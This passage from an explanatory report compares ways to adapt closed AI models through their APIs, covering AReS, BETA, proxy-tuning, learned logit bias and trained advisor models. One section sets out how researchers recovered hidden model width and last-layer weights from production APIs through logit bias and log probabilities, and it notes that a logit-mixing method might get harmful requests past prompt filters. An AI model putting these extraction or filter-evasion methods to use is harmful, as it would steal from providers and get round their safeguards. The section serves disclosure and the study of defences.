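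The comparison used ten image datasets with 16 training examples per class. CLIP stood in for the service. It matches images to written descriptions, so it can sort them into named classes without further training. The call counts below cover both training and testing on all ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Calls to the service | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 57.2% | 0.12 million | none |
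| BAR | 61.4% | 613 million | 186 hours |
| BlackVIP | 62.9% | 754 million | 198 hours |
| AReS | 65.4% | 0.02 million | 3.7 hours |
| AReS, with a return to CLIP where the local model is too weak | 69.3% | 0.06 million | 3.7 hours |
| Border trained with CLIP's true gradients | 74.4% | 17 million | 9.8 hours |

AReS needed one call for each of the 16,704 training images, over 99.99% fewer than BlackVIP's 754 million. At the price the researchers paid on Clarifai, about $0.0012 per image, those calls would cost about $20 for AReS and about $900,000 for BlackVIP.

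Large losses on two datasets are not visible in the average. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 68.8% on food images and from 65.2% to 43.2% on car models, because the local encoder could not match CLIP's pretrained knowledge. The version that returns to CLIP avoids these losses, but the customer must keep paying for every image in those tasks.

Comparing these methods with a local model trained alone shows how much the closed model contributed. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, AReS reached 85.7% and BlackVIP 73.3%. The local encoder, which is free software, reached 80.1% when trained on the same labelled images without calling the service. BlackVIP therefore did worse than the local encoder alone, while priming added 5.6 points. In another test, the service was an ordinary classifier with a fixed list of labels, and the researchers used all the training data. Training only a border on the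 local model gave 45.3% on average, compared with 34.8% for BlackVIP and 50.4% for AReS.

Priming is worthwhile only if the service returns detailed probabilities. When the service returned only its top label for each satellite image, AReS's accuracy fell to 70.7%, below the 80.1% from local training alone. AReS also gained little when the closed model had expert knowledge that the local encoder lacked. With a dermatology model as the service, accuracy on skin lesions rose only from 62.5% to 63.6%.

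Zhang, Cai and colleagues also prove that the local model's loss exceeds the closed model's by at most ε when each uses its best border. However, the proof assumes that the two models' logits already differ by no more than ε on average, so it shows that a close imitation performs almost as well as the original. Only experiments can show whether priming produces a close imitation, and the food and car results suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

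### Results on commercial services

The same paper tested the methods on EuroSAT with Clarifai and with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o did not return class probabilities, so the researchers asked it to write a confidence score for each class.

| Method | GPT-4o accuracy | Cost | Clarifai accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.4% | $14.60 | not applicable | – |
| BAR | 59.1% | $72.20 | 68.1% | $48.10 |
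| BlackVIP | 60.1% | $101.00 | 72.1% | $67.30 |
| AReS | 87.2% | $0.30 | 83.2% | $0.20 |

Much of the 27.8-point gain with GPT-4o probably came from the local encoder and the 160 labelled images, since local training alone had reached 80.1%. The results for BAR and BlackVIP are better evidence of how numerical search performs on a modern model. In one example, GPT-4o mentioned the pattern added to a photograph of a flower in its reasoning but still identified the flower from the same features. When small changes to the input don't affect a model's output, a search gets very little information about which changes help.

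Too few queries may be part of the explanation, though more would not necessarily have helped. If each image cost about $0.0018, as the testing bill implies, BAR's training on GPT-4o used about 32,000 calls and BlackVIP's about 48,000. On LLaVA, an open model that also reads images and text, BAR used roughly one million calls and BlackVIP roughly ten million, but they still scored 34.1% and 39.4%, below the unadapted model's 40.1%.

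### Adapting while the service is in use

AReS and BlackVIP need labelled examples. A customer may have none, for instance when a new phone starts producing blurred photographs that nobody has labelled yet. In *Adapting in the Dark*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues built BETA (Black-box Efficient Test-time Adaptation) for this situation. It adjusts a border as images arrive and, unlike AReS, keeps sending every image to the closed model.

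Without labels, the usual substitute for the loss is entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. Lower entropy means a more confident answer, but not necessarily a correct one. In one experiment, using CMA-ES to minimise a closed model's entropy on low-contrast images reduced accuracy from 32.6% to 4.1%, because the search found borders that made the model confident in wrong answers.

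BETA runs a small local model alongside the closed one and mixes their probabilities, weighting the local model 0.4 and the closed one 0.6. It then changes the border to lower the entropy of the mixture. BETA treats the closed model's probabilities as constants, so the gradient comes from the local model.

Suppose the local model gives a photograph a 70% chance of being a receipt and 30% of being an invoice, while the closed model gives 20% and 80%. The mixture is 40% receipt and 60% invoice. Lowering the mixture's entropy makes it more one-sided, so BETA changes the border to raise the local model's probability of "invoice". If BETA had used the local model's entropy alone, it would have changed the border to raise the probability of "receipt".

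To keep the border from ruining the images, BETA learns only from images on which the local model is reasonably certain, and it penalises borders that move the local model's predictions too far from those it makes without the border. Without these safeguards, accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately damaged photographs, fell from the unadapted model's 55.5% to 51.6%. With them, it rose to 62.6%. Three forms of numerical search, with 16 calls per image, scored between 54.5% and 56.0%.

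BETA made one call per image and took 48 milliseconds, compared with 45 for the closed model alone. The local model had a quarter as many weights as the closed one and reached 39.5% by itself, so its answers cannot explain the gain. Adapting it separately and averaging its answers with the closed model's gave 57.1%.

On Clarifai, BETA raised accuracy on low-contrast images by 5.2 points for $0.40, while numerical search needed more than $100 for a similar gain. But $0.40 paid for only about 120 images, so a 5.2-point gain would be about six more correct answers. In a larger test with a budget of $5 for each of 15 kinds of image damage, enough for about 23,000 images in total, average accuracy rose from 44.3% to 54.7%. Largely the same team developed AReS and BETA and also ran the rival methods, so independent comparisons would be useful.

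Labels still make a large difference when a customer can get them. On EuroSAT, BETA raised CLIP's accuracy from 42.0% to 53.3% without labels, while AReS reached 85.7% with 160 labelled images. The tax firm would probably do better to start by sorting a few hundred photographs by hand and training a local model than by using either kind of search through the service.

BETA also needs a local model that has some ability at the task. With a very small one, the gain on ImageNet-C shrank from 7.1 points to 2.7. If the local model cannot interpret the class names, as may happen with specialised medical codes, its predictions become nearly uniform and provide no useful signal for tuning the border. If the closed model is confidently wrong, the mixture pushes the border towards the same mistake.

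## What becomes possible when the interface reveals token probabilities?

AReS and BETA both relied on an image service that returned probabilities. A customer who can see a language model's token probabilities can correct its output by adjusting those probabilities before choosing each token, without changing the prompt or the weights.

The two relevant API features are log probabilities and logit bias. The first returns the logarithms of the token probabilities, usually for only the few most likely tokens. The second adds a chosen number to the logit of each listed token before the model picks the next one.

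### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, carried the effect of fine-tuning over from a small model to a large one. The customer takes a small open-weight model, fine-tunes a copy and keeps the original. At every step all three models read the same text, and the customer combines their logits:

z = z(large) + z(small, tuned) − z(small, untuned)

Suppose the tax firm has fine-tuned a small model on its old letters, and only three tokens could open the next letter:

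| Token | Large model's logit | Small, tuned | Small, untuned | Combined logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| "Under" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 24.5% | 86.7% |
| "We" | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Subtracting the untuned small model's logits from the tuned one's leaves only what fine-tuning changed. If the small model makes the same error about a figure before and after fine-tuning, the error cancels and the large model's prediction stands. Log probabilities work as well as logits, since the two differ by the same constant for every token. The models must share a vocabulary.

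The original experiments used Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from 2023. A tuned model with 7 billion weights steered untuned models with 13 and 70 billion. Averaged over five measures, steering closed 91% of the gap between the 13-billion model and its directly tuned chat version, and 88% of the gap for the 70-billion model. Results varied widely by task. On arithmetic word problems, steering raised the 70-billion model's score from 9.6% to 32.0%, while direct tuning reached 51.8%. On a test of truthful and informative answers, the steered 70-billion model scored 85.1%, compared with 79.6% for direct tuning. On programming tests, the steered models usually did no better than the small tuned model alone.

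Proxy-tuning also affected some tokens more than others. In arithmetic answers, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, but by only 0.056 to the right, where it gives the result. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style, not knowledge. This makes the method more promising for the tax firm's house style than for the new ceiling.

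Their one test on a closed model was much more limited. The GPT-3.5 API returned log probabilities for five tokens and could not continue a partly written answer, so they could adjust only one token and had to use multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, but the small model behind this gain was trained on articles retrieved for the same questions. To write a whole letter this way, the firm would need an API that accepts the draft so far and returns probabilities for the next token, and would have to call it separately for each token.

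Other methods learn how to combine the models. *CombLM* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre, 2023) trained a small network to mix the probabilities of a large model and a fine-tuned one 23 times smaller, which improved results by up to 9%. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) multiplied a large and a small model's probabilities and trained the small model on the product, so that it learned to correct the large one.

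Their tests used open-weight models in place of closed ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on a sentence-writing task, overlap with reference texts rose from 0.064 with three examples in the prompt to 0.267. On Adidas product descriptions, the test closest to house style, the combination scored 0.061 and a small model alone scored 0.051, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Hiranandani and colleagues urge providers to publish logits, which most of these methods need in full.

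### Fewer calls during training

Training a small model as part of a combination normally means querying the large model on every training example. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, replaced most of those calls with predictions from a Gaussian process. This is a statistical method that estimates an unknown value from known values at similar points, and also estimates how uncertain the result is. Their procedure has four steps:

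1. Pick about 1% of the training examples, avoiding near-duplicates, and request the large model's logits for them.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to those logits.
3. Train the small model using predicted logits in place of real ones, and call the large model only where the prediction is too uncertain.
4. In use, combine the small model with the real large model, much as in proxy-tuning.

As a simplified example, suppose the process has been fitted to one example, for which one logit is 2. If a new example has a similarity of 0.9 to it, the predicted logit is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the uncertainty is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, where 1 means no information. At a similarity of 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.96, so a call to the large model would be worth paying for.

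The paper's abstract reports that accuracy rose from 55.92% to 86.85% while API queries fell to 1.38%. Both figures depend on the baseline. The results below are averages over 11 tasks, with Llama2-13B standing in for the closed model. Consistent proxy tuning (CPT), an earlier method, calls the large model for every training example.

| System | Accuracy | Calls to the large model in training, relative to CPT |
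|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, untuned | 55.92% | none |
| Llama2-7B, fully fine-tuned, used alone | 85.33% | none |
| Proxy-tuning | 84.92% | none |
| CPT | 86.41% | 100% |
| Gaussian-process method | 86.85% | 1.38% |
| Llama2-13B, fully fine-tuned | 88.58% | not applicable, needs the weights |

The 55.92% baseline is the large model without tuning. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.33% by itself, so the rest of the method added 1.5 points. With a pair of Mistral models, the small one alone did slightly better than the combination, at 87.53% against 87.16%. The 1.38% figure includes only calls made during training. The customer still pays for the large model and runs two small ones for each question.

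Xie and colleagues also tried a commercial service, Qwen-Plus, which returned the five most likely tokens. The task was to say whether one text implies another, so "yes" and "no" were almost always among the five. Fitting the Gaussian process took 31 calls. Accuracy rose from 90.91% to 93.45%, or seven more correct answers out of 275. The tuned 14-billion-parameter model they paired with it scored 92.36% alone, three fewer correct answers than the combination. A firm with enough labelled examples for this method should therefore first check whether it needs the closed model.

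### One correction for every step

Proxy-tuning computes a new correction for each token. A logit bias is simpler to use because the customer sends it once with the request and the service applies it throughout the answer. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to learn a single list of biases from the model's own answers.

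They began with a standard objective from reinforcement learning. Let p₀ be the base model's probabilities over complete answers, q the adapted probabilities, and r the reward for an answer. The aim is to choose q so as to maximise

E[r] − τ · KL(q ‖ p₀)

The KL term measures how far q has drifted from the base model, and τ sets the price of drifting. For each prompt, the solution is to reweight every possible answer y by its reward:

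q*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied token by token, this becomes a correction to the next token's logit. For a candidate token a, the ideal correction is

log E[exp(r/τ)]

where the average runs over all the ways the base model might finish the answer after writing a. For their accuracy tests, Cohen and colleagues defined the reward so that the exponential is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ideal correction is then the logarithm of the chance that the answer will turn out correct if the model writes a next.

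Given only the request, the tax firm's model opened a letter with "Under" 12% of the time and otherwise with "Thank". If letters opening with "Under" pass the firm's checks 80% of the time and those opening with "Thank" pass 40% of the time, the corrections are ln 0.8 and ln 0.4. Their difference of 0.69 doubles the odds of "Under" and raises its probability to 21%. The change is modest because the objective penalizes departing from the base model.

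This ideal correction depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. The learned bias replaces it with one number per token, the logarithm of the same expected value averaged over prompts and positions. This is exact only if each token's advantage over the others is the same for every prompt and position. For example, "Under" may be a good first word for a letter, but a fixed bias favours it just as much in the middle of a sentence.

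To estimate the numbers, the customer has the base model write many answers, scores them and samples positions from each. Each time a token appears, the method divides the answer's reward weight by the probability the model gave that token and adds the result to the token's total. A token with a 1% chance counts a hundred times as much per appearance as one with a 100% chance, so rare tokens don't get low totals just because they are rare. This step needs token probabilities but no gradients. The method adds a small constant before taking logarithms so that tokens that never appeared don't get a bias of minus infinity.

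Cohen and colleagues prove that the bias helps if the fixed correction is close enough to the ideal one, but the condition is strict. With a reward between 0 and 1 and answers of 1,024 tokens, the guaranteed gain is at most 0.25 minus 11.3 times the largest mismatch across the whole vocabulary and every point the ideal model could reach. If that mismatch exceeds about 0.022, the proof guarantees no gain, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

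Those experiments ran entirely on open-weight models. On 5,000 competition problems from MATH, the bias raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 30.30% to 33.14%, a gain too large to be explained by the choice of problems. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test used only 45 questions, so this was a rise from ten correct answers to thirteen. LoRA trained with GRPO got fourteen, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as the stronger method overall.

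They also trained the bias to shorten answers to MATH problems without losing accuracy. The lengths are averages in tokens:

| Model | Base | Learned bias | LoRA with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018.1 | 1,017.6 | 276 |

The bias had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so nearly all of its answers must have reached or approached the limit, leaving the method few short ones to learn from.

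The learned bias values may explain why the gains are small. The accuracy bias raises the probability of tokens that end the answer and lowers it for tokens such as "Question" and "Lesson", which the model produces when it starts drifting into a new exercise or a web page. It cannot help the model work out which theorem applies. For the tax firm, a bias might suppress stock phrases and prevent rambling in its letters, but it could not identify the right statute.

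The size of the bias is a further obstacle on a commercial service. The Llama bias has 128,256 entries, one per token, and about 1,700 of them (1.3%) stand out clearly from the rest. In early 2024, OpenAI's API accepted biases for at most 300 tokens. A customer could send the 300 largest entries, but both versions that Cohen and colleagues tested adjusted the whole vocabulary, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain.

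### What the probabilities give away

Providers have a reason to restrict these features, which comes from the last step of a language model's computation. The layers before it condense the text so far into a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. The model then multiplies h by a fixed table of weights W, with one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W · h

The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers, so most conceivable lists of logits cannot occur. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden vector h of one number, and W = (2, 1, −1), the logits are (2, 1, −1) when h is 1 and (6, 3, −3) when h is 3. Every output lies on the same line. With two numbers in h, the outputs fill at most a plane, and with d numbers, they fill a space of at most d dimensions.

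An outsider can use this to measure d, the width of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sent random prompts to a model, collected the logits and counted how many of the results were independent (not combinations of the others). For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, the count grew with each query until it stopped at 2,048, which is the model's true width.

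Commercial APIs did not return full lists of logits, but users could reconstruct them from log probabilities by using logit bias. Suppose a rare token's logit is 12 below that of the most likely token, far too low for the API to report it. Adding a bias of 20 puts it 8 above, so the API reports both tokens, with log probabilities 8 apart. Subtracting the bias from 8 gives the original difference of −12. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) calculated that recovering one complete set of 100,000 probabilities from an API that returns five tokens would take 25,000 calls.

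Carlini and colleagues used such methods to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The recovery cost under $20 and was complete except for a transformation that outputs alone cannot determine. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated that model's width at about 4,096. One layer is not enough to run a copy of a model, but the width is a clue to total size, which providers often keep secret. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

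Finlayson and colleagues argue that the same leak can also help customers. Each model's outputs fill a different space, which shifts when the weights change, so the space works as a signature. A customer could use it to check which model a service is running, or whether the provider has updated it without notice. For that reason, they would prefer providers to keep the features. The attack and the learned bias rely on the same two features, so restricting one also hampers the other.

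In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) later found structure that extends beyond a single token. They arranged logits in large tables with a row for each prompt and columns for many possible continuations. Every row was approximately a weighted combination of the same modest number of patterns. The width of the last layer does not explain this, since it limits only the next token's logits.

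The strength of the i-th pattern falls roughly as i^(−α). The number of patterns needed for a given accuracy stays fixed as the table grows if α is above 0.5, but increases with the table if α is below 0.5. For OLMo-7B, an open model, α was about 0.54, while a smaller OLMo model had an α of about 0.37 before any training. OLMo-7B's value is close to the threshold, and nobody can build the table of all possible prompts, but α stayed nearly the same as the tables grew to up to 10,000 prompts.

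Golowich and colleagues wrote a target prompt as a weighted combination of nonsense prompts, made by shuffling tokens. They then generated a continuation of the target using the token probabilities OLMo-1B gave for the nonsense prompts alone. The resulting probabilities were closer to the model's real ones than an earlier training checkpoint's were. This method might one day get a harmful request past a filter that reads prompts. In their experiment, though, finding the weights required first querying the model on the target prompt, which a filter could have caught. They expect that a different model could supply the weights, but they did not test this.

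They also proved that anyone who can query logits can efficiently learn a close approximation of a model with this structure. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they showed that finished answers alone are not enough in the worst case. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops the theory further. The theorem does not provide a practical way to copy a frontier model, but it gives providers worried about distillation another reason to withhold logits.

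Logits can also reveal information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's highest logits to recover attributes of the input that the user's question did not ask about. The classifiers did better than chance with only the top 20 logits and as few as 100 training examples. A company that passes log probabilities on to its own users may therefore disclose more than the text of the answer does.

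### Which services still return them

No single list of current restrictions exists, and the evidence for individual services is uneven. For log probabilities from OpenAI and Google, it consists of the forum complaints already described:

| Service | Log probabilities | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Top 20 from one GPT-5.2 model, none from a smaller one | Documented, according to Cohen and colleagues |
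| Google Gemini | Available from 2.5 Flash, not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash | No recent evidence |
| Qwen-Plus | Xie and colleagues got the top five in 2025 | No recent evidence |
| Microsoft Azure and Fireworks | No recent evidence | Documented, according to Cohen and colleagues |

Cohen and colleagues checked the documentation in May 2026, but a documented option may still fail on a particular model. Software for running open-weight models, such as vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, also supports logit bias, but anyone running it already has the weights and can use LoRA.

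The tax firm should send a test request to the exact model it plans to use. If the response includes five or twenty log probabilities, the firm can adjust one-token answers, such as the category assigned to a client's question. It can also pass cases to a person when the top answers have nearly equal probabilities. Correcting a whole letter token by token requires more information than such an API provides, so the firm would do better to use a small model that works on the finished letter.

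## Can a small model you own steer a large one you do not?

A small model can work with a large one through text alone, either by choosing among several drafts that the large model writes or by writing advice that the customer adds to the request. Because the customer owns the small model, they can train it with exact gradients. Neither design needs the token probabilities that proxy-tuning relies on, since the large model only has to accept text and return finished answers.

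### Choosing among drafts

BBox-Adapter, which Sun, Zhuang and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model of 100 to 300 million weights to give each answer y to a question x a score g(x, y). This score reweights the large model's own probabilities, p₀, as the reward did in the theory behind the learned logit bias (Z again scales the total to 1):

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(g(x, y)) / Z

Suppose the tax firm's model writes in the house style 40% of the time and chattily 60% of the time, and the small model scores house-style letters 2 and chatty ones 0. Multiplying each share by the exponential of its score gives 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the house style's share rises to 83%. The firm never sees p₀ but doesn't need to, because the drafts it receives are samples from it. In practice, the method keeps the drafts with the highest scores.

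To train the scorer, the customer mixes one good answer, such as a real letter from the firm's files, with several of the large model's drafts. The loss falls as the good answer's score rises relative to the others. If the real letter scores 1 and two drafts score 0, the letter's share of the summed exponentials of the scores is 58% and the loss is −ln 0.58, or about 0.55. Raising its score to 3 increases the share to 91% and cuts the loss to 0.10. The customer then generates new drafts with the updated scorer and repeats the training on those, so the small model keeps learning from errors the combined system still makes.

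The scorer guides the large model's answer one sentence at a time. For example, it keeps three partial letters, gets three possible next sentences for each from the large model, scores the nine extended letters and keeps the best three. A ten-sentence letter would need about 90 generated sentences.

The table gives percentages for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the best of the tested adapters on each task. Paid fine-tuning means training through Microsoft's service on the same tasks.

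| Test | Model alone | With BBox-Adapter | After paid fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (questions that need several unstated facts) | 66.6 | 72.3 | 76.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5 | 74.3 | 69.9 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful and informative answers) | 77.0 | 83.6 | 95.0 |
| ScienceQA | 72.9 | 79.4 | 79.0 |

Training the adapter for StrategyQA cost $3.48, compared with $153 for fine-tuning. But answering a thousand questions with it cost $5.37, about 13 times as much as using the model alone, because of the extra drafts. A version that picks among complete answers cost $2.20 and kept about two thirds of the gain.

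Some of the improvement in mathematics may come from the search itself rather than from how the scorer was trained. When Sun and colleagues trained the scorer with a cruder method, predicting masked words, GSM8K accuracy still rose to 70.8%. On StrategyQA, the same crude scorer lowered accuracy to 61.5%, so the ranking loss mattered a great deal there.

A scorer also can't supply an answer that none of the drafts contains. If all of the tax firm's drafts give the ceiling as 5,000, choosing among them will not produce 3,000. When Sun and colleagues applied the adapters trained with GPT-3.5 Turbo to Mixtral, a weaker open-weight model, accuracy rose by 4.1 points on StrategyQA but by only 0.15 on GSM8K.

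Choosing among the large model's answers works better for matters of taste. *HYDRA* (Zhuang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a scorer with a base shared by all users and a small "head" for each user. A new user needs only a new head, which the system trains on that person's history while the base stays fixed. A second model of the same design picks the past records most useful for the current request. Across five personalisation tasks, the two models together achieved an average relative improvement of 9% over prompt-based methods. The tax firm could train a head for each partner.

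### Writing advice

Advice can put information into the request that the large model would not have produced itself. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, call the small model an advisor and the large one a student, and they built three versions:

- In the two-step version, the advisor reads the question and writes advice, and the student answers with both in front of it.
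- In the three-step version, the student drafts an answer, the advisor comments on the draft, and the student revises it. This doubles the calls to the large model, but checking a draft is an easier job for the advisor than guiding an answer from nothing.
- In the multi-turn version, for agents that act over many steps, the advisor reads what has happened so far and writes new advice at intervals, every five steps in the experiments.

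They also considered letting the student decide when to ask, but found that frontier models rarely did.

The advisor learns through GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA was tested against. It writes several pieces of advice for each question. The student answers once with each piece, and a scoring program gives every answer a reward. The advantage of a piece of advice is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the tax firm's advisor writes eight pieces of advice for one client's question, and two of the resulting letters pass every check. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful pieces each get an advantage of 1.73, and the other six each get −0.58. Training then makes the advisor more likely to write the successful advice and less likely to write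 the rest. Only the advisor's weights change, so training doesn't require gradients from the student. If all eight letters pass or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the advisor learns nothing from that question.

### What the trained advisors achieved

Asawa and colleagues trained open-weight advisors, mostly small Qwen models, with cheap students and then gave the same advisors to stronger students. They tested three specialised tasks. In RuleArena Taxes, the student calculates the amount due or refunded from a taxpayer's details and the complete filing instructions. They used the easiest level, with 75 training and 25 test examples. The second task is translating Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, into English, with 200 training and 50 test examples. Its score, chrF, measures the overlap of short character strings with a reference translation. The third is an agent task,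 repairing faults in one software library, with 56 training and 49 test issues. For this task the table gives the average number of steps, so lower is better.

| Task | Cheap model alone | Untrained advisor | GEPA | Trained advisor | Stronger model, alone and with the same advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini, 64.8 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 76.8 | GPT-5.2, 67.2 and 85.6 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini, 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 45.8 | GPT-5, 46.2 and 47.8 |
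| Agent steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.1 | 13.7 | not run | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 31.7 and 26.3 |

With GPT-5.2, the gain on the tax test is 18.4 points, or between four and five more correct answers out of 25. The percentages don't match whole numbers of questions, so they must be averages over repeated runs. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of randomness in the answers, but not the effect of which 25 questions were chosen.

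For the software agent, an unresolved issue earned no reward, and a resolved one earned

0.5 + 0.5 · (40 − steps) / 40

A repair in 20 steps therefore earned 0.75 and one in 10 steps earned 0.875. Faster repairs scored higher, but speed could never make up for a failed repair. The untrained advisor made Gemini 2.5 Flash faster but cut the share of issues it resolved from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training the advisor brought the share back to 61.2% and kept most of the speed gain. The abstract lists a 24.6% reduction in steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3 Pro's reduction was 17%.

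The gains were clearest for preferences the student had no way of knowing. In one experiment, five named users each wanted reviews of a particular length, and the reward rose as the length approached the user's preference. Early in training, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words for a user who wanted ten, but by the end it recommended eight to ten. The average reward on 50 test prompts reached 0.94 out of 1. Advisors also learned preferred reading levels (99.6% correct) and ways of explaining mathematics (0.948 out of 1), while GEPA barely improved on the unadapted model. When paired with GPT-5, the advisors raised scores on these tasks from 40–60% to 85–100%.

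With 100 users, the length reward was 0.62 without help, 0.63 with a prompt that listed every user's preference, and 0.85 with an advisor. GPT-4o mini evidently has trouble finding the right entry in a long list. But if the tax firm already knows how long each client likes a letter to be, ordinary software can insert that client's preference into the request, and the firm doesn't need to train an advisor.

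GEPA could use the scoring program as many times as the advisors could, but its tax score was still below that of GPT-4.1 mini alone, probably because it was tuning a revision procedure that already made the answers worse. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between GEPA and a trained advisor in a larger comparison. It trained an 8-billion-weight advisor on tool-use tasks from the BFCL-v3 benchmark, with three training runs and 320 test tasks. Training on the reward alone, as in Advisor Models, raised Gemini 3.7 Flash from 57.8% to 61.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 54.9% to 58.9%. GEPA raised them to 59.4% and 58.0%.

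AdviSD reached 67.8% and 63.1% by also learning from written corrections. After an imperfect attempt, another model identifies which advice should have been different. AdviSD learns from a correction only if the advisor gave no advice, or if its advice noticeably changed its own prediction of what the large model would do. Learning from every correction gave only 62.7% and 59.7%, so most of the benefit came from this selection.

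### How much of the work does the small model do?

A trained advisor might solve the problem itself and have the large model copy the answer. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) name this as a limitation for self-contained problems such as mathematics, where the best advice is a full solution. The advisor is then an ordinary task model, and the customer pays for a large model that adds little.

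The Kalamang results raise this doubt because Qwen2.5 7B, when Asawa and colleagues trained it to translate directly, scored 42.4, not far below the 45.8 of GPT-4o mini with its advisor. Untrained, Qwen2.5 7B scored 31.2. A 3-billion-weight advisor raised that to 39.0, about 70% of the gain from direct training. As with the methods that combine logits, the firm should check how well the small model does alone.

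### What training costs

A customer pays the provider for every answer that the large model writes during training. Asawa and colleagues give the example of 200 training questions, 20 passes through them and eight pieces of advice each time:

200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 calls

They estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. At ten cents a call, it would cost $3,200. That is why they trained the advisors with cheap students and transferred them to the frontier model afterwards. The tax task had fewer examples, 75, but made 40 passes over them, so with eight pieces of advice per example again, it would need 75 × 40 × 8 = 24,000 calls. The customer also needs computing power to train the advisor, and these experiments used a machine with eight data-centre GPUs.

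One alternative to reinforcement learning is to work out good advice after seeing the results. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026), a financial research agent answered each training question under four strategies. A teacher model that could see the grades then chose, from a fixed list, the advice that would have helped, and an 8-billion-weight advisor learned to predict that advice from the question alone. If no strategy beat the agent's usual one, the correct advice was to keep it. At about a dollar per run, answering all 1,819 questions four times would have cost around $7,000.

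The agent belongs to Samaya, the company where Koyluoglu works, and already led the benchmark used for the test. Over 220 questions, the advisor raised the share of grading criteria the agent met from 52.9% to 56.6%, and the cost per question from $0.93 to $1.14. At its own high-effort setting, the agent met 56.0% of the criteria at $1.81 per question.

Koyluoglu also tested advice on a small shopping agent, where it raised the rate of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 23.2%. Most of the gain came from telling the agent exactly which size and colour buttons to click. That part of the advice alone raised the rate to 19.4%, and a simple text-matching program could have produced it from the customer's request.

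### Training a model to write prompts

An advisor has to run on every request. A prompting policy, the small prompt-writing model mentioned earlier, learns in much the same way but writes instructions that the customer can reuse for a whole task. Sayana and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For reasoning tasks, they also showed Flash-Lite earlier prompts with their scores and written criticism, which cut training steps by about half.

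They tested tool use on τ-bench, in which a model handles customer requests by changing records in a shop's or an airline's database. Success rose from 73.9% to 91.3% on the shop tasks and from 65.3% to 83.3% on the airline tasks. GEPA reached 82.6% on the shop tasks and 79.2% on the airline tasks. The shop figures match 17, 19 and 21 successes out of 23, so GEPA may have been only two tasks behind. They also simplified the benchmark by putting all the customer's details into the opening request, whereas in the original the model has to get them through conversation.

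*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained a 9-billion-weight model to read ten of another model's attempts, marked right or wrong, and write one reusable prompt. On a set of puzzles, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 51.6% with the trained model's prompts and 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model. But training required about 128,000 answers, because it tried each of 12,800 prompts on ten questions. On a logic benchmark outside its training, the prompt writer reached at most 54.4%, while a fresh GEPA search reached 65.5%. GEPA is cheaper to try for a firm with one task, while training a prompt writer makes more sense for a company that needs prompts for many similar tasks.

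### When advice makes answers worse

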